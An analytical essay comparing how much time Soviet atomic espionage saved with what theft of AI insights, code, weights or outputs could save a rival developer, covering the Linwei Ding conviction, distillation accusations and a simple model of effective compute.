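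In the last row, the country gets its bomb in June 1961 with or without the stolen design. A stolen report on reactors would be far more useful. If the report brought the plutonium forward by a year, the country would have its bomb a full year earlier.

The savings from two thefts can't simply be added together, either. Suppose the reactor report brought the plutonium forward by two years, to June 1959. The report alone would save only 17 months, because the country would have to wait until January 1960 for its own design. The stolen design alone would still save nothing, but the two together would save 24 months.

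### Finding the uranium

In 1945, Soviet leaders thought getting uranium would be the slowest part of building a bomb. Shamberg cites the memoirs of Boris Chirkov, the secret police colonel who ran the Central Asian mines. Chirkov recalled Stalin telling him that the Soviet Union should have its own bomb within about five years, and that Kurchatov had assured the Politburo this was realistic if he could get uranium.

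Before the war, uranium had few uses beyond a yellow pigment, so few people had prospected for it and most people thought it was rare. Gordin reports that General Groves's Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body, controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo.

The Soviet Union's own uranium ore was poor. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the search for it back to a mine in what is now Kyrgyzstan that opened in 1908 to supply radium. In 1927, Soviet geologists located a better deposit at Taboshar in Tajikistan, but its ore was also low-grade. By 1940, producing uranium cost ten times as much as producing any other metal, and at the end of that year Soviet scientists had 1.5 tons of it.

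In November 1942, after the spies' reports had helped persuade Stalin to back an atomic project, the State Defense Committee ordered the creation of a uranium industry. The spies therefore helped work on the uranium supply start earlier, but that work achieved very little during the war. The Committee reopened the Taboshar mine and searched for new deposits in 1943 and 1944 without finding any. Donkeys, and occasionally camels, carried ore down from the Pamir Mountains. In April 1945, the mines had 565 workers, including construction workers.

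Moscow also tried to buy uranium from the United States in 1943, under the Lend-Lease program of wartime aid. Groves let a small order through because he feared that a refusal would hint at the American project, and he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory (Oleynikov, 2000, *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*). The Soviets received 10 kilograms of uranium metal and 300 kilograms of uranium compounds.

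In a letter to Beria of 29 September 1944, Kurchatov described the enormous effort abroad and called the state of Soviet uranium work "completely unsatisfactory". By then he had read hundreds of stolen reports but had almost no uranium to test them with, much as a company might steal an AI method and lack the chips to use it. In December 1944, Beria's secret police took over the uranium mines and made prisoners work in them. But the ore was no richer, and in May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide. His research reactor, F-1, would need about 46 tons of uranium, and the first production reactor another 150.

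Most of the uranium for these reactors came from Germany. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went there in May 1945. They learned from a factory's records that a company had shipped several hundred tons of uranium, and they had one of the company's managers arrested. Under interrogation he admitted that it was in a town called Neustadt. There were ten Neustadts in the Soviet zone, and in the tenth the physicists found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide, stored in barrels at a leather tannery. Another team found almost as much at a plant in Oranienburg, north of Berlin. Kurchatov put the total at 300 tons of oxide and other compounds, and Khariton recalled that Kurchatov thought it had saved the project a year. The only fissile material the spies supplied was Nunn May's laboratory samples.

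After the war, the Soviet Union mined much more uranium, at home and in the Eastern European countries it controlled. The table gives Shamberg's figures in tons of uranium.

| Year | Central Asia | East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 |

In 1947, the Central Asian plants processed about 2,700 tons of ore for each ton of uranium they obtained. Wellerstein points out in *Rare Photos of the Soviet Bomb Project* (2012) that forced labor let the Soviets use ore too poor for the United States to mine economically. Groves had also underestimated how much uranium there was in the world. The Trust's monopoly covered only known deposits, so it mattered less as the Soviets found more.

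By the beginning of 1950 the Central Asian mining organization had more than 18,000 employees. Kirkus Reviews, summarizing Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, mentions hundreds of thousands of prisoners in the uranium mines and elsewhere. Another 45,000 or so people built the plutonium plant. A total in rubles would be a poor measure of the effort, since prisoners did much of the work and the state set the prices. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Holloway's (2004) review of a Russian history of the industry, describes how the hurry led managers to neglect their workers' safety and damage the environment.

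Wellerstein calls the supply of raw uranium the "key setter of the timetable". That is certainly true up to 1946, but Shamberg's figures make it doubtful for the last two years. Soviet-controlled mines had produced at least 335 tons of uranium by the end of 1947, including 60 tons from Eastern Europe in 1946. F-1 and the production reactor together held about 196 tons. By the time the production reactor started in June 1948, the mines might therefore have supplied enough ore for it even without the German uranium, although refining takes time and wastes some of the metal.

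The German uranium mattered most for F-1, which could hardly have started in 1946 without it. Engineers used F-1 to work out the size and operating conditions of the production reactors, so a delay to F-1 would have delayed those reactors too. Their delay might have been shorter, because design of the production reactor had begun in March 1946, nine months before F-1 ran. Kurchatov's estimate of a year is plausible, but it looks like an upper limit.

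### From uranium to plutonium

A reactor works only if its materials are very pure, because traces of some elements absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The Moscow Electrode Plant had to replace all its equipment before it could make suitable graphite, and F-1 needed about 400 tons. The Soviets relied for uranium on Nikolaus Riehl, who had been chief scientist at Germany's leading uranium producer. His group worked at a former munitions plant in Elektrostal, near Moscow, largely with equipment that Soviet teams had stripped from German factories. The process consumed metallic calcium, which the Soviet Union could not yet make, so planes brought it from Germany for most of a year.

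Production of uranium metal got under way between June and November 1946. Kurchatov started the F-1 reactor only weeks later, so at that point anything that sped up production of the metal also brought forward the reactor's start.

The production reactor in the Urals was so important that Kurchatov and Boris Vannikov, who headed the directorate that managed the project, lived near the site for more than a year. The reactor still lost more than two months of operation to early breakdowns and repairs.

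The chemical plant then recovered about 100 grams of plutonium from each ton of uranium, using 11.6 tons of nitric acid and 2,000 tons of cooling water per ton. Obtaining six kilograms of plutonium therefore meant dissolving about 60 tons of highly radioactive uranium, more than the entire load of F-1.

On 14 April 1949 the metalworkers produced their first piece of plutonium metal, which weighed 8.7 grams. By early August they had finished the two hemispheres for the bomb. This is the first date on which the Soviet Union certainly had enough usable plutonium for one bomb.

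### Which chain finished last

The test followed within about four weeks of the plutonium being ready, so the explosives, the detonators and the test site cannot have delayed it by more than a few weeks. The Soviets already had the stolen design and were waiting for plutonium. Even a perfect set of drawings from Los Alamos would hardly have made the test any earlier.

The stolen design may still have saved time, because without it Soviet physicists might have finished a design only after the uranium and plutonium were ready. If the mines and reactors had gone ahead as they did, the time saved would be the gap between August 1949 and the date when the physicists would have had their own design ready to test.

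A reliable design also reduced the risk of wasting plutonium. Early in August 1949 the Soviets had finished only one set of plutonium hemispheres, and a failed test would have destroyed it. They would then have had to find the fault and wait for the plant to make another set, so a design mistake could have made the schedule depend on plutonium production again.

Gordin thinks that material obstacles slowed the Soviets most, but he also argues that physics was the only part of the work that Stalin could not speed up by terror. This makes the stolen design more valuable than the material shortages alone suggest. The faster Stalin forced the mines and plants to produce plutonium, the longer the country would have had to wait for its physicists to finish their own design. They might still have been ready in time, because they had begun the theory during the war, when they had no uranium to work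 with, and so had several years before the plutonium arrived.

### Whether stolen information shortened the material chain

Espionage had its clearest influence on the choice of plutonium. Early in 1943, Kurchatov read in the stolen material that the products of a "uranium pile", or reactor, might replace uranium-235 in a bomb. This prompted him to go back to articles that American physicists had published in a public journal in 1940, and on 22 March he wrote to Pervukhin about a bomb made of "eka-osmium", his name for plutonium.

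Choosing plutonium probably saved time, because a uranium-235 bomb would have had to wait for an enrichment plant. Holloway reports that the Soviet gaseous diffusion plant had its own start-up problems.

Kurchatov also had to choose a type of reactor. A heavy-water reactor needs ten to fifteen times less uranium than other types, which should have appealed to a country with so little. But the project's technical council gave priority to graphite reactors in September 1945. The reports that Kurchatov listed in July 1943 were split almost evenly, with 32 on heavy water and 29 on graphite, so the number of reports on each did not determine the choice.

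That was probably the right decision, because the first Soviet experimental heavy-water reactor was not complete until April 1949. Knowing that the Americans had already made plutonium in graphite reactors must have made it easier to risk scarce uranium on that design. The council met before the Russian translation of the Smyth Report was ready, so the stolen reports may have mattered more here, although the English text had been public for weeks.

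The Joint Committee stressed the false leads that the Soviets could avoid, above all the two discarded methods of separating uranium-235. But the United States had built its three separation plants during the same few years, so a country that built only the best one would save a great deal of labor and steel but little time directly. Because the Soviet Union was short of labor and steel, saving them would also have saved it some time.

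In practice, the Soviets went on exploring several methods. In December 1945, when they already had Fuchs's reports on gaseous diffusion, they set up design bureaus for diffusion and for electromagnetic separation, which the Americans were about to abandon. German scientists on the Black Sea coast worked on electromagnetic separation and centrifuges, and another laboratory worked on heavy water. The stolen papers helped the Soviets decide which method to put first, but they kept working on the others. This weakens the Committee's argument for research more than for full-scale plants, since the Soviets did choose diffusion as their main method of enrichment.

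The Soviets also still had to do the hardest work after learning which method was best. The filters in a diffusion plant need about a million microscopic pores per square centimeter, and in December 1945 the project opened a competition among Soviet institutes to develop them. The Soviets also had to supply the machinery and train the people who ran it. As a rough comparison, Britain had much the same information through Fuchs and his British colleagues, but Shamberg dates its mastery of the process to 1956, seven years after the Soviet Union's. Britain had other priorities and far less labor available, so this is weak evidence about the value of information, but it does suggest that resources accounted for much of the difference.

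Information about manufacturing may have helped more, because it reached people who had a plant and could apply it at once. Riehl's group learned from the Smyth Report about a faster way to purify uranium with ether, and had the process ready by June 1946. The group also improved production by making the metal from uranium tetrafluoride instead of uranium oxide, as a scientist from a Moscow institute had suggested. He did not say where he got the idea, and Riehl assumed it came from spies. Oleynikov mentions a rival account in which another Soviet institute had already tried the method in 1944.

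Soviet specialists later boasted that they had worked out how to make uranium metal in six months, while the Americans had needed 23. That 17-month difference is the best sign that the Soviets saved time on materials by not having to start from nothing. But it reflects what they learned from the Smyth Report and the Germans as well as anything the spies supplied. The six months also leave out some earlier work, since the Soviets had made their first ingot in 1944.

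Intelligence gave the Soviets similar practical help by warning them about xenon poisoning, but they could have discovered the problem themselves, as the Americans had. The breakdowns of 1948 and 1949 show how many other problems they had to solve on the spot.

Gordin is therefore right that shortages and industrial problems set the pace for most of the project, and the Committee is right that stolen information could save work on uranium and plutonium. How much time it saved there is harder to establish, but a few months seems more likely than a few years. The Soviets could not use the early reports until they had uranium, and much of the later guidance was also available from the Smyth Report or from German specialists. Any larger saving of time would have to come from information about the bomb's design.

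## What can be stolen from an AI developer

Soviet spies delivered descriptions of bombs, reactors and separation plants, along with a few laboratory samples. They could not deliver a working bomb, and a single stolen bomb would have given Moscow only one to detonate or take apart. A thief at an AI company could also take descriptions, but could take the finished product too, because it is a computer file and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

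A thief might steal algorithmic insights, code and training recipes, model weights, or outputs. Code and training recipes show how the insights are implemented, including the programs, the settings and the order of the steps. Outputs are the answers a model gives its users. A rival can collect them and train another model on them, which is called distillation.

| What the thief takes | What it gives at once | What the thief must still supply | Nearest atomic counterpart |
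|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic insight | An idea to use in every later model | Working code, data, compute and engineers | Fuchs's description of implosion |
| Code and training recipes | A tested way to build a model or run a data center | Data, compute and the work of adapting the code to other hardware | Plans of the Oak Ridge plant, sketches of the explosive lenses |
| Model weights | A working model | Chips and software to run it | None |
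| Outputs | Examples of what a stronger model can do | A model to train on them, and the compute to train it | Fallout from a test, which chemists can analyze for clues to a bomb's design |

The boundaries aren't sharp. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organization RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that one training recipe can exist as code, as a document and in its developers' memories. They count the code as part of the insight. Separating the code from the idea is better for estimating how much time a theft saves, because a team that gets only the idea still has to write the program and make it work.

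### Insights, recipes and code

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a stolen insight is valuable because the thief can apply it to one generation of models after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers the model toward the answers they prefer. A rival that had learned of this method before its inventors published it would not have gained a model to run, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful.

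Fuchs's account of implosion was valuable in the same way. It was useless without fissile material, but the Soviets could apply the principle again in RDS-2. But a plutonium bomb would not work without implosion, whereas most AI insights make a model somewhat better or cheaper. A developer that lacks one can often make up for it with a different method or more compute.

Code and recipes save the thief more work. A recipe records which of many possible settings worked, so the thief can skip the experiments that failed, much as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought the Soviets could skip the inferior ways of separating uranium. However, a recipe suits its developers' own machines and data, and code written for one company's own chips will not run on another's without changes. The Soviets had a similar problem with gaseous diffusion. They knew the process from Fuchs but still had to develop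 the filters themselves.

### Weights and the B-29

An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), examined the theft of weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. They concentrated on weights because the file combines the results of everything that is hard to obtain, namely compute, data and methods. They cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words a model processes. A thief with the weights would need only the compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. It might be possible to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

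The Soviet Union did once obtain a rival's finished product, though it was an aircraft rather than a bomb. In 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the war with Japan, so it interned the crews. It also kept the planes, and in 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 as exactly as he could.

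Tupolev's engineers took one plane apart, used another for flight training and kept the third as a reference. They measured, weighed and drew roughly a hundred thousand parts, then had to find Soviet factories that could make them. Even the aluminum skin was hard to copy, because American mills rolled sheet in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills in millimeters. For each panel, the engineers had to pick a slightly thicker or thinner sheet and work out how that changed the plane's weight and strength. Soviet industry also had to learn to make unfamiliar alloys, plastics and electronics. The copy, the Tu-4, used Soviet engines and guns. It first flew in May 1947, nearly three years after the first B-29 had landed.

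The captured bomber showed the Soviets exactly what to make and, unlike drawings alone, proved that the design worked. But they still needed factories, metal and labor for every plane they built, much as they would have with stolen drawings. Someone who steals a model's weights, by contrast, can make a thousand copies for almost nothing. If plutonium could be copied like that, the Soviet Union could have stolen a single bomb and would not have needed its uranium mines, reactor or chemical plant.

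Copying also makes a theft of weights hard to undo. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither leak depended on a foreign intelligence service, which shows how little effort it can take to spread a finished model once a copy has leaked.

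Stolen weights give the thief only the model that existed on the day of the theft. The Tu-4 had the same weakness. It entered service just when jet fighters were making such bombers easy to shoot down, as American B-29 crews found over Korea. A thief can adapt stolen weights with further training, study them for traces of the methods behind them or use the model to help with research. But building a better model takes methods, data and compute. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model.

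### Outputs and distillation

In distillation, developers collect a stronger model's answers to many questions and train their own model to give similar ones. They do not need the stronger model's source code or weights, as Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

A rival that distills a model gets its behavior but not the methods that produced it. The rival must already have a model good enough to learn from the examples, and it has to choose questions that draw out the abilities it wants. Distillation has no good atomic counterpart, because a rival can train its own model on the outputs. Chemists can learn something about a bomb from its fallout, but nobody can build a bomb out of fallout.

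A company that distills American models could still overtake their developers if it also does research of its own. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Chinese companies distill American models and so "can never get ahead of us", according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, but that would be true of a company that only imitated. Soviet designers copied the 1945 American bomb and surpassed it two years after making the copy, although by then the Americans had better bombs as well.

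### RAND's account of insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide algorithmic insights into three categories according to the stage at which developers use them:

- Pretraining and training-time insights improve a model before or during its main training. They include new architectures, better training algorithms, ways of cleaning and selecting data, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and compute.
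- Post-training insights improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one.
- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster or cheaper to run, or get better answers out of it. One example is having the model write out intermediate steps before it answers.

Training-time insights have historically brought large and lasting gains, and post-training insights can also make a model much more capable. Even a small team could use post-training or deployment insights to improve a publicly released model without paying for a full training run. A thief with few resources might therefore gain more from a modest post-training technique than from a major new architecture.

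The researchers then name four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect. The first is its size and complexity. Some insights take a few sentences to explain, so an employee could remember them, while others are training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code. The second is access. A technique that hundreds of engineers need for their work is harder to keep secret than one known to a small team. At Los Alamos, for instance, Seborer saw much less of the bomb than Fuchs did.

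They also consider the medium, or whether an insight exists in documents, in software or only in experts' heads. The last property is observability, or how much outsiders can infer from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. But the behavior of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, showed everyone that such models were possible and worth building. The bombing of Hiroshima likewise showed that an atomic bomb was feasible.

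An insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability, which is how easily it carries over to other models and hardware, and its shelf life, which is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or someone else discovers it. Shelf life also limits how much time a theft can save. If a rival would have found a method by itself in six weeks, stealing it cannot bring the rival's next model forward by more than about six weeks.

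The most important finding for a comparison with the bomb is that more strategically valuable secrets do not seem to be easier to defend. The researchers' example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Attention lets a model weigh the relevance of each part of a text to every other part. Participants in the study said an idea this compact could leak in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The Manhattan Project had compact secrets too, but nobody could pass on its most valuable product, plutonium, in conversation.

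This finding is based on expert judgment. Of the twenty experts in AI research, safety, hardware and software security who took part in the study, ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed separately. They rated how feasible various forms of theft would be for attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. The study also drew on follow-up interviews and a literature search. This evidence is reasonable support for the claim that a valuable insight can be easy to steal, which one good example is enough to show, but weaker support for the claim that value and ease of defense have no overall relationship, because nobody listed insights and scored each for both.

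The participants worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal too much without meaning to. This matches the history of Soviet atomic espionage, in which all the important leaks came from people with legitimate access.

The study does not estimate how much time a theft would save. Its summary warns that stolen insights "could compress years of AI progress", but the researchers say they did not try to quantify the effect of stealing any particular insight. The warning therefore deserves about as much weight as the Joint Committee's figure of 18 months, which also came without a calculation.

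### The conviction of Linwei Ding

The clearest case of proven theft from an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied confidential files to a personal account. During that period he also discussed a job as chief technology officer with a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan.

According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a networking component and the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the number of files at more than 500, but prosecutors alleged more than 1,000 in their 2025 indictment and presented evidence at trial about more than 2,000 pages.

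In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the seven theft convictions, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison.

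The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His lawyers argued at trial that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors had not shown that he meant to use them for his company or for China. Pending these appeals, prosecutors have proven the theft but not that he stole for a foreign state.

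Chhabria seems to have described the theft in two different ways. In August he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Mint reports that at the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Both descriptions could be fair if Ding collected files thoroughly but had only a vague plan for using them.

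The files explained how to build and run the machines on which models are trained. They were not weights, and most were not insights about how to train a model. Ding's nearest atomic counterpart is therefore Russell McNutt, who gave the Soviets the design of the gaseous diffusion plant, rather than Fuchs, who described the bomb. In a Zhisuan document from November 2023, Ding referred to his experience with Google's computing platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He probably understated the work involved, since the Soviets still had much to do after they had the plans for a diffusion plant. The prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had replicated the platform, and the case provides no measure of any time saved.

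On 19 October 2026 the U.S. State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a share in the company. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

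Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, notes that the sanctions were the first use of an American law on trade-secret theft against Chinese entities. A week later China proposed rules that would let it punish foreign companies for stealing Chinese trade secrets. Sanctions are a government's decision, so they add nothing to the court's findings.

### Suits over departing staff

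Some of the accusations are between American companies. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that it had hired xAI employees to get source code and knowledge of how xAI runs its data centers. OpenAI denied any interest in other companies' secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had alleged misconduct by its former employees but not by OpenAI, though she allowed xAI to file an amended complaint.

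Theft is difficult to separate from ordinary hiring in such disputes. An engineer who takes only skill and experience generally breaks no law, but may save the new employer as much time as one who illegally takes files.

### Accusations of distillation

American companies and officials allege campaigns by Chinese developers that are far larger than anything in these court cases, but the evidence comes from the accusers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting the abilities of its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic conceded that distillation is a common and legitimate training method, but objected to competitors using it covertly and in breach of its terms of service.

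In April the White House made a similar charge in a memorandum. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

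The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the activity had begun by late 2024. They described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Anthropic made new accusations that month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. It accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed the largest campaign to operators linked to Alibaba, according to 93.5 The Lloyd.

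China's commerce ministry replied that the charges had no basis in evidence or law. It called distillation "a neutral technical method" that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers had distilled Chinese models, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Among the accused companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, and Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to AFP's *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

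The complaint of double standards has some merit. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a newspaper's claim that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model, among others, to generate early training data. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. Both points bear on whether the accusers are entitled to complain, but they don't help establish what the Chinese companies did.

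Anthropic can observe its own side of the exchanges, so its count of them is probably better evidence than its account of their purpose. It can't see how a competitor trained its models or how good they would have been without the exchanges, and it has a commercial interest in the dispute. The agencies say that companies using this strategy "see significantly shorter AI development timelines", but "significantly" could mean a few weeks or more than a year.

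A company can at least see distillation on this scale, because its own model answers the questions. The theft of a compact insight may leave no record, so the lack of a proven case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. In 1951, six years after the war, the Joint Committee's list of atomic spies still left out Hall, Koval and Seborer.

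## Computing capacity: what a stolen AI method is worth without the chips

A spy can't send chips home in a message, just as Soviet spies couldn't send uranium or reactors. A company with too few chips may get little out of a stolen method, as Kurchatov got little out of the spies' reports before he had uranium. But a better method can partly make up for a shortage of chips, and any serious rival already has some chips and can get more.

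### Effective compute

Researchers often use the term "effective compute" for the compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho of the research organization Epoch AI, explains the idea. Suppose a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute. A developer with 10,000 chips can then do what took 20,000 chips with the old method, so its effective compute has doubled.

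A country still waiting for its plutonium gained no time from a stolen bomb design, however good. But a method that doubles efficiency helps an AI developer as much as doubling its chips would, however few it has, so stealing one should nearly always save some time.

The same multiplication limits what the thief gains. A rival with the same methods as the leader but a fifth of the compute has a fifth of the leader's effective compute.

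### How fast methods improve

The value of a one-year lead in methods depends on how much methods improve in a year. The usual estimate is threefold, meaning that the same performance takes about a third of the compute a year later. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on how well each predicted standard texts. The paper fits a formula relating a model's performance to its size, training data and date. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

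That figure is now out of date. It covers only pretraining, the main stage of training, and leaves out later refinements such as teaching models to reason at length. The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Ho calls this "clearly false" in his essay, and it is a problem when estimating the value of a theft, because a thief wants the methods that one developer has and another lacks.

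Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of methods from that of compute, it compared families of models that a developer had trained in several sizes with the same recipe. Only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data. The central estimate was a sixfold improvement a year, but the three families' results ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold.

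*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the other estimate. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. From 2023 to 2025, the estimated fall was 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the data. The author's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

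Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. The data are very noisy. The compute needed to reach one level of capability fell twofold a year, while the compute needed for another fell 30,000-fold. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable for this reason and added that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests. But the same reader predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year, so the reader and the post did not differ greatly on the size of the effect.

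More recent work has not settled the matter. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), trained small models with a public recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer recipes and data together improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data contributed a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (27 October 2026), notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

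| Source | What it measures | Improvement per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | About 2 to 5 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models at the frontier of capability | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 20-fold (overall guess) | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including later refinements | 10-fold (Anson Ho's guess) | 2 to 50 |
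| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small models with public recipes and data | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |

Several of these estimates are not independent of one another. Ho worked on three of them, and MIRI used Epoch AI's figures for training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for its range of twofold to sixfold. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, which seems to agree with the other estimates, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that similar figures can measure quite different things, since some concern the cost of training a model and others the cost of running it.

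Threefold and sixfold are both reasonable figures to use in an example. The narrow range for the small models reflects only the statistical error in that experiment, so it doesn't mean we know the rate at the frontier that precisely.

### A leader and a rival

Suppose a leader has five times as much compute as its rival, and its methods are one year ahead. If methods improve threefold a year, the leader has 15 times the rival's effective compute.

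The *International AI Safety Report* says the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If both developers keep up that pace while their methods improve threefold a year, each one's effective compute will grow 15-fold a year, and the rival will reach the leader's present position in one year.

Now the rival steals all the leader's methods and can use them at once. Its effective compute triples, which leaves a fivefold gap. At 15-fold growth a year, closing that gap takes about seven months, so the theft has saved about five months.

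The table shows the same calculation for other rates of improvement in methods. In every row, the rival starts 12 months behind and its compute grows fivefold a year.

| Methods improve per year | Effective compute grows per year | Months behind after the theft | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 4.9 | 7.1 |

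Raising the rate of progress from threefold to sixfold adds only about six weeks to the time saved. Faster progress makes a year's worth of methods more valuable, but the rival would also have caught up sooner without stealing them.

If *m* is the yearly improvement in methods and *c* is the yearly growth in the rival's compute, the result is:

time saved = lead in methods × log *m* ÷ (log *m* + log *c*)

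The time a rival saves by stealing better methods equals the lead in methods multiplied by the share of the rival's growth that comes from methods, measured on a logarithmic scale. If methods contribute threefold growth and computing contributes fivefold, that share is about 41 percent, so stealing a one-year lead saves about five months. The time saved can never be longer than the lead in methods.

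In this model, the months saved by a theft depend on how fast the rival's supply of chips is growing, not on the size of the compute gap. A shortage of chips instead limits how close the rival can get to the leader. If the leader had 20 times the rival's compute instead of five times, the theft would still save about five months, but the rival would be 13 months behind afterwards, compared with seven in the original example.

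*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) suggests a smaller role for methods at the frontier. It compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributes 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best ones to compute. If methods accounted for 10 to 20 percent of growth, a one-year lead in methods would be worth between one and two and a half months of overall growth.

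That is probably too low. In their data, compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold in less than two and a half years. Fivefold growth a year would have produced only about a 50-fold increase, so the figure may reflect which models were in the dataset more than growth across the industry. If compute grew less, methods would have to explain more of the improvement. Their results also differ for smaller models, where some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. A thief who wants a cheap model of moderate ability could therefore gain much more from stolen methods than one who wants the best model in the world.

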